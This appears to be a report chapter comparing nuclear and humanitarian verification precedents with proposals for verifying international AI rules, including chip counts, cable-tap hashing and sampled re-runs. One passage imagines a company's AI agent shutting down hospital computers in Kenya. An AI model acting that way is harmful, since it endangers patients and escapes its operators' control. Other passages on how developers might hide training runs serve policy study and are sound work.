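The special detector was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed yes-or-no result. A germanium crystal recorded the energies of the gamma rays, which differ from one radioactive material to another. Software checked whether the energies matched those of the declared material and showed the result with a green or red light. The device then deleted the measurements.

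This protects the secret but makes the device hard to trust. The host may suspect that the device is storing the data, and the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green. The Norwegians and British therefore designed it together and built one prototype in each country from simple, commercially available parts. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original away to examine. Customers of Crypto AG, the Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines, had no comparable way to check what they bought.

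#### What went wrong

The barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it, and they had high confidence that they had tracked the same object from start to finish. Other parts of the exercise went less well. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors could not satisfactorily seal the vehicles, and they could not seal tools that the hosts had covered to hide their shape. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could take measurements unsupervised. They used the hosts' equipment inside the secure area, but nobody checked whether it was genuine.

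The inspectors also tested the limits of the agreement by asking to measure the bomb outside its container. The Norwegians refused because they suspected the inspectors wanted a longer look at its shape. The British players later admitted that this was partly true.

A more serious problem was that nothing in the exercise could prove that the object in the first container had been an Odin bomb. Torland could have presented a lump of the right material in a convincing case and kept the bomb. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. The inspectors looked at serial numbers and censored documents, but a host can forge those. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantling, but that its role in confirming the warhead's identity was unclear.

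A further exercise, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, was more realistic and less successful. Britain was the host and Norway the inspector. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to wait for questions. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the container was made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether someone could fool the detector. The two governments acknowledged in a second paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), that the inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

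In 2012 the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. By then the barrier could check whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material, without revealing the ratio. The two governments still called it a research tool. The work continued in a four-country partnership, which held an exercise at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

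Norway contributed good laboratories and its status as a state without nuclear weapons. Norway and Britain are both in NATO, so neutrality played no part, and the results are less useful as a guide to inspections between rivals. Britain agreed to the experiment as an ally, yet still told the Norwegians too little once they entered one of its weapons sites. No nuclear power has yet used the method to let a non-nuclear state verify the dismantling of a real warhead.

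### Earthquake experts prepare for a test ban

The Norwegians and British were preparing for a treaty that did not exist. Seismologists had done the same for a ban on nuclear tests, which countries did later agree on. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a ban needs a worldwide network of instruments and people who can tell the two apart. In 1965 Sweden proposed that countries share their seismic data, in what became known as the "detection club".

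*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives an insider's account of what followed. After experts met in Geneva in July 1973, two young researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden formally proposed one at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), then the main forum for disarmament talks, and the conference set it up that July. A Swede chaired the Group of Scientific Experts from the start, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary. Soviet and American scientists took part in its early sessions.

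The group's task was to specify a monitoring system, and it left negotiating a ban to diplomats. Stations would report a few figures for every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only if another country asked for it. The first small trials, in 1978, used telex and the meteorologists' network for weather data. Larger tests followed in 1984 and 1991, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third large test began in January 1995, and more than 50 countries eventually joined it.

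When governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996, a prototype of its monitoring system had been running for 20 months. The treaty's organisation in Vienna later took over the software. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the group's work. He had helped to lead the group, but the smooth handover supports his claim.

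The experts could not create the political will for a ban, and they waited twenty years for it. The treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The network is operating anyway and has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

### The offer that Washington declined

Sweden also took part in a more political attempt to monitor nuclear tests. In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the nuclear powers to halt the arms race. In October 1985 they asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop testing for 12 months and offered to help verify the pause (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985).

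Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests that August. In December he urged Reagan to accept the six countries' offer, which at that stage involved placing instruments on their own territory. A White House official objected that the monitoring would have to be "comprehensive enough to do the job", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*.

The six leaders answered that objection in August 1986 in Ixtapa, Mexico, with a detailed plan, published in *Reunión del Grupo de los Seis* (1986). They proposed five to eight linked seismic stations around each of the three test sites then in use: Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya. Instruments that close could detect explosions well under a kiloton. The six would also send observers to 20 to 30 existing stations in each country to check that the staff ran them properly and reported all the data. They were ready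 to start at once and continue for a year.

When Moscow next extended its pause in testing, the White House replied that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. Reagan's officials had said all along that they needed tests to keep American weapons reliable. Better instruments could not remove that need, so the offer from the six addressed a lesser obstacle.

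Reagan preferred to deal with Moscow directly. In a March 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine an American method of measuring explosions. The method could verify a limit on the size of tests, and such a limit would let testing continue. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory, and by 1990 they had agreed on new inspection rules.

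The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, did get access. It needed only Soviet consent, unlike the six governments, and ran seismic stations near the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to UNIDIR, they found that the rock there was much harder than in Nevada, which explained why American seismologists had thought some Soviet tests were over the legal limit.

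### What could carry over to AI

An AI company might let a jointly built device read its training records if the device reported only whether a run had stayed under an agreed limit, but it would be much less willing to show those records to a foreign engineer. An information barrier for AI would need the same joint design and spare parts as the Norwegian and British one. It would probably be harder to check, because modern computers are far more complex than a gamma-ray detector with two lights.

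*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. This is a fair point about predicting how a model will behave, but it applies less to the size of a training run, which requires chips, buildings and electricity that inspectors can measure.

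Inspectors of AI training would face almost the same initialisation problem. A developer could show them the records of a harmless training run and hide the real one. Inspectors could later use a code computed from those records to check that nobody had altered them, but not that the developer had presented the right ones.

Material accounting does not work for model weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium reduces the closing stock by 8 kg, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the books still balance. The thief can also run the copy the same day, so an inspector who discovered the theft a month later would be too late to prevent its use.

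Chips are a much better fit. They are physical objects from a small number of factories, and inspectors could count them one by one, so the errors that trouble a plutonium plant would hardly arise. It is even possible to estimate a significant quantity. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one H100 performs roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the Californian threshold for a frontier model, would therefore take

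10²⁶ ÷ (1.3 × 10²²) ≈ 8,000 chips

running for a year. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now, but this figure would need regular revision as chips get faster and compute thresholds go out of date. A count also reveals nothing about what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need other methods for that.

Iraq's example is a warning about undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, more than 80 times the quantity above. Inspectors who visited only declared data centres could account for every chip there and still miss a frontier model trained elsewhere. They would need to compare their counts with the manufacturers' sales records and have the right to visit other buildings.

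The NPT is a poor model for deciding whom to inspect. Its strictest checks apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to show inspectors. A similar arrangement for AI would exempt the United States and China, and therefore most of the AI development that matters. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected governments to be less willing to pay for costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority, but said this might change as the risks grew more pressing. Washington and Beijing now discuss those risks, but neither has offered to admit inspectors.

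The Swedish proposal of 1976 is probably the easiest of these efforts for a small state to copy. A standing group of engineers could work out how to tag and count chips and report the results, without a mandate to negotiate limits. It would need American and Chinese members from early on, which the present network of AI testing institutes does not have. The seismologists practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which revealed no secrets. Chip inspectors could similarly practise in Norwegian or Singaporean data centres, with some chips hidden, and find out how many they miss before anyone asks to count chips in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

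## Neutral bodies in war: the Korean armistice and humanitarian law

In Korea in 1953, Swedish and Swiss officers had to look for real weapons on behalf of two sides that had just fought each other for three years. This was harder than the exercise in which Norway and Britain, who were allies, practised inspecting a dummy warhead. The Korean inspections ended in 1956. Neutral bodies that work on humanitarian law, the rules protecting civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war, have achieved more in some cases, mostly because they asked less of governments.

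### The commission in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 was meant to freeze the military balance between the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, and the armies of North Korea and China. Neither side could bring in extra troops or weapons. Each side could replace soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month, and swap a worn-out gun or aircraft for another of the same type and effectiveness.

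A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check this. The armistice defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea (Jonsson, 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC and the First Turbulent*). A country's alliances made no difference. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet satellites. American officials criticised the commission's composition as soon as the armistice was signed.

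On paper, the inspections worked like this:

1. The armistice named five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, including harbours and railway stations. All troops and weapons had to pass through them.
2. Each side reported its troop movements daily. It also reported every incoming shipment of weapons and what became of the items being replaced.
3. A team at each port checked the traffic against the reports. Ten mobile teams waited at Panmunjom, the site of the armistice talks, to investigate suspected violations elsewhere.
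4. Each team had four officers, two from the countries that each side had nominated.
5. The commission sent its findings to a separate body in which officers of the two opposing sides sat together. It could not punish anyone.

In North Korea, the teams had to give two hours' notice before inspecting and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week at Manpo, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described a visit by about 30 people to the railway station at Sinuiju in November 1953, where they found many boxes of apples. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, a Czech account, also cites internal reports of false information and insufficient help from the North Koreans.

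The commission often could not agree to send a team. In May 1954 the British minister Selwyn Lloyd explained in a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard that a two-to-two vote prevented any action. The previous October, the UN Command had asked for an inspection of Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had brought in fighter jets hidden in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members held up the request. When a team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's logbook to find out whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The four countries could not agree on what to write, so they sent no report.

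The South was more cooperative at first, though Grafström found the UN Command careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the teams there faced restrictions much like those in the North. Around New Year 1955, South Korea's chief of police advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave because he could not guarantee their safety.

### Why the inspectors left

Sweden and Switzerland soon wanted to withdraw. Sweden's UN ambassador said in December 1954 that it was hard for a small country to keep supplying so many qualified people for a task they could not carry out. Even so, the two countries resisted American pressure to leave, because leaving on American terms would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. They preferred to shrink the operation. A letter of May 1955, catalogued by the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis (1955), describes a proposal to keep three ports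 on each side and staff each remaining team from two countries instead of four.

*Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records a US plan to suspend the commission's work in the South for as long as the Communist side was in default. The UN Command announced the suspension on 31 May. It said North Korea had submitted 162 reports on weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had submitted 1,969 over the same period. By 12 June all the teams were back in Panmunjom.

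North Korean cheating was only part of the reason. The UN Command's commander had proposed in January 1955 that the United States get rid of both the commission and the ban on new weapons, because they hampered his forces. In June 1957 the UN Command dropped the ban too, in a statement that an American general read to the North Koreans, as Time's *KOREA* describes. By then the United States had announced that it would bring nuclear warheads to South Korea. Even inspectors able to document the North's violations could not have made the United States keep to a limit it no longer wanted.

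Sweden and Switzerland still keep a small presence at Panmunjom. North Korea forced out the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, when Czechoslovakia split, and the Polish one in 1995. Jonsson argues that the commission still helps keep the peace because it signals that the armistice is in force. Officers on both sides told the Swedes in the late 1950s that they valued the commission. This is weak evidence that it helps, since the two large armies there also deter each other. It does suggest that a neutral presence can last after its original job has ended, perhaps because it no longer obstructs anyone.

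A different voting rule would have eased the deadlock. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another member, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. In Korea, two votes out of four could block an inspection. But no voting rule could have produced the logbook at Uiju. Grafström also thought that effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on both sides, not five.

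### A fact-finding commission that waits for permission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has a narrower task, which is to establish the facts about alleged serious violations of humanitarian law after they happen. Governments provided for it in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on the protection of war victims, and it was set up in 1991. Switzerland, which keeps the official texts of those treaties, provides the commission's secretariat in Bern. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026), the commission's 15 experts give their findings to the parties in confidence and do not pass judgment.

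The protocol avoids the Korean deadlock. An inquiry panel normally has seven members, none of them nationals of the countries at war. The commission's president appoints five after consulting the parties, and each side appoints one. Neither side can therefore block the panel's work with its own appointee.

Starting an inquiry is much harder. A state can accept the commission's authority in advance, but only for conflicts with other states that have done the same. In every other case, the parties must agree to each inquiry. *Fact-Finding in International Law and the Role of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding* (Braverman, 2026) traces this rule to the 1974–77 negotiations, when some governments wanted compulsory inquiries and others saw them as an intolerable intrusion on their sovereignty.

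The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission told the UN that 78 of the protocol's 175 parties had accepted its authority, most recently Andorra and Honduras. The United States has not joined the protocol, and China has joined it without accepting the commission's authority. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The commission has never conducted an inquiry under its main mandate. It has worked on two cases, both under a second provision that lets it offer its "good offices" to restore respect for the law.

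#### One explosion in eastern Ukraine

The first case began on 23 April 2017, when an explosion hit an armoured vehicle near Pryshyb, in a part of eastern Ukraine outside the government's control. The vehicle belonged to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body to which Russia and Ukraine both belong. The explosion killed a paramedic and injured two monitors. The OSCE asked the commission to investigate, and Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador, led its team.

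The investigators interviewed witnesses, examined the vehicle and the site, and commissioned a medical analysis of the injuries. OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation* identifies the likely cause as a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, probably laid only a day or two earlier. The monitors were probably not the target, because they rarely used that track and had planned the patrol late, which left little opportunity to lay a mine for them. But civilians drove there often, so anyone who had recently put an anti-vehicle mine on the track had broken humanitarian law.

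The team did not say who laid the mine. OSCE (2017) explained that criminal responsibility was outside the investigation's mandate, and a mine's country of manufacture does not show who laid it. Some evidence may also have been lost in the long delay before the team reached the site. Still, the finding mattered to the OSCE, which had to decide whether someone was targeting its staff.

Braverman thinks the inquiry also eased tensions and opened the way to private talks about mines, but infers this from the public summary because the full report is confidential. Braverman also wrongly treats Russia's refusal to accept the commission as a legal obstacle in 2017. Russia did not withdraw its acceptance until 2019. The obstacle was that an organisation made the request, and only states can start a formal inquiry.

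#### Poland asks about Gaza

On 1 April 2024, Israeli forces killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The commission offered its services to the victims' governments, and Poland, which had lost a citizen, accepted within days. Israel has never accepted the commission's authority, but because Poland was not fighting in the war, the commission could prepare a report for it without the consent of the warring parties. The commission completed the report, and Poland approved of it.

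Braverman calls this a clever workaround but warns that its legal basis is shaky. The protocol requires consent for an "enquiry", and establishing the facts of a killing looks very much like one. Under the commission's own rules, good offices may follow an inquiry but not replace it. But UN resolutions have mentioned inquiry and good offices separately and welcomed the 2017 mission. Switzerland also accepts, in its published description of the commission, that a party affected by an incident can ask for help in this way.

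The workaround lets investigators start work, but it does not get them into an army's headquarters without that army's consent. Governments still take some interest in the body. In November 2026 they met in Bern and elected a new set of experts, including Nataliia Hendel of Ukraine, who received votes from 43 of 70 states (Mukhina, 2026, *Backed by 43 of 70 states, Ukrainian female expert joins Geneva Conventions’*).

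### The annual meeting that governments refused

The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, lack the regular meeting that most large treaties have for members to discuss how well they are keeping the rules. In the 2010s, Switzerland tried to create one with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private organisation founded in Geneva in 1863, whose governing members are all Swiss.

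In December 2015, after four years of consultations, the two partners proposed a voluntary annual meeting. According to Digital Journal's *Red Cross meet fails to agree on global plan to track rules*, a group led by Russia objected that the meeting would become another UN Human Rights Council, where governments publicly criticise each other's records. ICRC staff replied that they did not plan to publish individual countries' failings. Nine states submitted a rival draft shortly before the conference opened, and neither text won consensus. The ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, called the result disappointing (ICRC, 2015).

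Governments agreed only to keep talking, under conditions that severely limited what they could discuss. The ICRC and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Factual Report on the Proceedings of the Intergovernmental Process on Strengthening Respect* (2019) lists the conditions: every decision needed consensus, any outcome had to be voluntary, and delegations could not discuss particular conflicts. Between 101 and 120 delegations attended each of the five formal meetings from 2016 to 2018. The process ended in March 2019 without creating the forum.

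Switzerland had strong advantages as a convener, including its role as keeper of the treaties, a respected partner and eight years to work. It asked governments only to meet, not to accept inspections, but it failed because the consensus rule gave a veto to those with most to fear from scrutiny. The ICRC has since tried a looser method. In 2024 it launched a political initiative with six states, including China and France, that others can support at any time. According to the ICRC, 111 states had done so by late 2026, and a conference in Jordan was due on 7 December.

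### Why prisons let the Red Cross in

The ICRC's prison visits are the best evidence that a neutral body can get inside places a government would rather keep closed. In wars between states, the Third Geneva Convention gives ICRC delegates the right to visit prisoners of war and speak to them in private. In civil wars, the ICRC can only offer to visit, and many governments accept.

ICRC delegates ask for the same terms everywhere. They want to see every prisoner and every part of the building, talk to prisoners without guards present, record their names, and come back. In return, the ICRC reports only to the authorities that run the prison. It normally goes public only when violations are serious and repeated, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims, as it did over Myanmar in 2007. International courts have accepted that its staff do not have to testify about what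 they saw.

The bargain works because both sides benefit. The government avoids a scandal and learns early what its own guards are doing. In a war between states, it also has soldiers in the enemy's prisons and wants someone to visit them.

Confidentiality got ICRC delegates into Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, but it also let the authorities who read their warnings act slowly. In October 2003 the delegates saw prisoners held naked in dark cells, broke off their visit and demanded an explanation. They reported the abuse to the American authorities and said nothing in public. The world learned about it the following spring from photographs taken by guards, and the ICRC's report came out only because someone leaked it to a newspaper.

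### Rules for private security companies

The closest precedent for AI is probably the one involving private security companies. Governments hired tens of thousands of private guards for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it was often unclear which country's law applied to them. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Switzerland and the ICRC had begun talks on the problem in 2006.

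The result was the Montreux Document of September 2008, which 17 states endorsed, including the United States and China. It set out what existing law already required of states that hire private military and security companies, states where these companies operate and states where they are based. It created no new law, but it made about 70 recommendations, for example on how to vet a company before hiring it. About 60 states now support it, along with the EU, NATO and the OSCE, but Russia does not.

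An industry code followed in 2010, with rules on the use of force, detention, vetting and training. More than 700 companies had signed it by 2013, when an association opened in Geneva to monitor them. Members had to pay fees, obtain certification and accept checks, and only about 135 companies joined at the start.

Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold a third of the seats on the association's board. Independent auditors first certify a company against a recognised standard. The association then reviews the company's own reports, visits some of its operations and handles complaints, with expulsion as its heaviest penalty.

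Critics find this too weak. The British charity War on Want has long argued that voluntary schemes give governments an excuse not to legislate, and a UN expert group on mercenaries has pressed for a binding treaty. The worst offenders also have no reason to join. Russia's Wagner Group, accused of massacres in several African countries, did not join.

The code has the most force where a customer or a law requires it, because otherwise a company that faces expulsion can leave the association. The US State Department made membership a condition for its main contracts for guarding diplomats. Since 2015, Swiss law has required security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to commit to the code.

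### Watching AI companies instead of armies

A Korean-style commission for AI would let the United States and China each nominate two countries to inspect data centres. The advantage is that each power would have inspectors it trusted on every team. Prominent proposals have instead used the IAEA as their model. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits. Its inspectors would work for the authority, so their governments could not instruct them to vote against an inspection.

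If rivals insisted on a mixed commission, either half should be able to order an inspection and publish its own findings. That would prevent deadlock but make spying a greater worry. The Americans suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak officers in Korea of espionage, and model weights are much easier to steal than fighter jets.

Fact-finding after an incident requires less access. In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent body to investigate cyberattacks by governments. For AI, the good-offices route is the more useful part of the precedent. Suppose an American company's AI agent shut down hospital computers in Kenya. Kenya could invite investigators to examine the computers without Washington's permission, much as Poland asked for a report on Gaza.

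The investigators would need the company's logs to learn why the agent acted as it did. A company can delete its logs on a schedule, so they may not last as physical evidence does, such as a crater that stays in a road for months. Developers would therefore have to agree beforehand to preserve records and hand them over. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could include such a promise, but neither government has published one.

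Some confidential access already exists. The British and American AI institutes have tested some models before release by agreement with the developers, who get the results first. A body that followed the ICRC more closely would also talk to engineers in private, return regularly, and keep the right to speak out if a company ignored serious warnings. The interviews may be the most valuable part, because staff often know about problems that no test of the finished model would find.

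This arrangement has a limit when the purpose is to reassure a rival. The ICRC visits prisons to improve conditions for the prisoners, so it can succeed without telling outsiders what it found. An American official who wants to know whether a Chinese company is keeping to a limit on training gains nothing from a report that only the company reads. The visitors could publish a bare yes or no, like the green and red lights on the Norwegian and British detector, but every "no" would be a public accusation, so companies would be less willing to let them in. Governments at war also have a reason to accept visits they dislike, because the enemy holds some of their own people prisoner, and AI companies have no equivalent reason.

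A code with certification requires the least from governments and suits companies best. The AI industry is roughly where the security industry was in 2010. Sixteen AI companies signed promises in Seoul in 2024, but no association checks whether they keep them. Auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers a company's procedures and does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed standards, and members would not trade certain AI products and components with countries that failed. The penalty would fall on the whole country, so a company could not escape it by resigning from an association.

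The Montreux method would be harder to repeat, because it depended on a large body of existing law, and very little international law deals specifically with frontier AI. But states have general duties, such as not knowingly letting their territory be used to harm other states. Lawyers could set out what these duties require of a country where a developer is based, one that hosts its data centres, and one that buys its models. Switzerland could begin that work with any governments willing to take part. China and the United States both accepted the same approach in 2008.

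## A data centre that rival powers could trust to check AI rules

An inspector who walks through a data centre learns little beyond the number of machines in it, because a chip training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, somebody has to examine the computation itself, which means handling model weights, training data and private messages. No developer would show these to a rival government.

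Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way round this. Developers would fit simple recording devices in their data centres. The rival states would jointly build another data centre, preferably on neutral soil, where computers could check the recordings without showing them to anyone. The team, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as training runs spread over many small sites and armed forces that use the models. It concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but a few years of serious work would probably make it possible.

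### Checking a limit on training

Suppose two powers agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Oxford proposal leaves much of the engineering open. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have since designed a recording device, and a check that used it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors count the chips, examine the wiring and monitor the doors from then on.
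2. Technicians fit splitters to the optical cables. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which sends a copy of the light to a recorder and contains no electronics.
3. The recorder turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters computed from the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but changing even one bit of the data produces a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
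4. The developer keeps the full data and writes a log of what each segment was, for example an hour of training on a named model or a batch of answers to customers.
5. The inspectors later pick segments at random. The developer sends the encrypted data for those segments to the neutral data centre, which computes the hashes again. A mismatch means that somebody has altered the data.
6. Computers there repeat the calculation with the same code, inputs and settings, and compare the result with the log.
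7. The neutral data centre reports pass or fail to both sides and wipes its memory.

Both powers read the checking software before it runs, but neither sees the other's data. Recent AI chips support this with a feature called confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the machine's owner can't read it and certifies which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as suitable for checks on a single chip but not yet for certifying a whole frontier training run.

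The log also has to show how much computing each model took. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use for this:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps 40% of that. A company that trained a model on 20,000 of them for 90 days would have used

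10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 20,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is within the limit. But the same chips could perform another 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in the rest of the year, enough for a forbidden run. The log therefore has to cover everything the chips do, including work that has nothing to do with the rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The developer passes if too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation.

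A developer could also split a long training run into two legal ones by starting the second from the weights the first produced. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues propose that the developer declare the starting weights of every run. A developer that claimed a model was new would have to show where the random numbers in its initial weights came from.

### How many segments to check

Repeating every calculation would cost about as much as the original work, so the inspectors take a sample. Suppose 1% of the logged segments are false, and a re-run always recognises a false one. Each random check then has a 99% chance of missing the fraud, and n checks find at least one false segment with probability

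P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the developer falsified 1% of the records, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of catching it, and 300 would have a 95% chance. The total number of segments makes almost no difference. For a 95% chance, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the share of records that are false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified only 0.1% of the records.

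A year-long forbidden run would need about 8,000 H100s. That is 1% of 800,000 chips, so 300 checks would suit a very large site or a group of sites. At the company with 20,000 chips, the same run would take up 40% of the year's work, so six checks would be enough.

These numbers hold only if the inspectors choose the segments after they receive the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could falsify only the segments that nobody will check. The numbers also depend on re-runs detecting every false segment. If re-runs detected only half of them, 300 checks would catch the developer 78% of the time. If the developer found a way to falsify segments that re-runs could never detect, no number of checks would help.

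Honest segments can also fail a re-run, because AI chips do not always add numbers in the same order and rounding errors therefore differ slightly between runs. If one honest segment in a thousand failed, about a quarter of 300-segment audits would raise a false alarm. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every glitch as cheating, but that a cheat can also pass off a failed check as a glitch. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failure.

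Tolerating small differences also lets a developer hide information in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a developer controls every answer from 200,000 chips and smuggles out 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same result each time fixes this weakness. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

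The recorder also cannot observe training, because it sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It can reveal the results of a secret training run as they leave. To observe the training itself, inspectors would need more recorders on the cables between groups of chips, which carry far more traffic. They would also have to be sure that data could not leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio transmitter or a signal sent along the power line.

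These checks cover only declared sites, as did the nuclear safeguards that missed Iraq's secret programme. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's design, Cankaya calls undeclared sites "a very important, upstream problem" but leaves them out of scope, saying the solutions are more political than technical.

### Other layers, and a draft treaty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to undeclared chips. This working paper, by researchers at the American research organisation RAND and elsewhere, describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which might reveal a violation that the others missed.

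| Layer | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record, made by the chip, of what it ran | Rivals may distrust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | The data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total activity to compare with the log | Somebody must build trusted computers for the re-runs |
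| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | They work only if enough people know and someone is willing to talk |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The Oxford proposal relies on the first two layers and treats sensors as a useful extra. The three layers that involve people are cruder, but they could start much sooner. They also apply to hidden data centres, since an electrician, for example, may know about a building that was never declared. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

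Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden computing power mainly by tracking chips, because only a few companies make them and a secret building is hard to spot. They are less optimistic about re-running segments because it needs a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They place more hope in physical access and point out that inspectors inside a building can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

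The toughest rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but need five years to reach the upper one, so the rule leaves hobbyists and small laboratories alone but stops them training a banned model in any reasonable time.

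The draft also restricts research. According to the estimate Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years, and a fixed limit on FLOP would no longer prevent much. Inspectors would interview researchers to check whether they were working on banned topics, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

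Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft also gives small states little say. An Executive Council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and might later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The two powers would keep their own means of checking each other. Other members would mostly help find chips and control their export.

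### What it would take, and what engineers have tried

Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install recording hardware in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the chips in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one design for a secure processor, fitted to existing chips, would take less than two years to develop and test.

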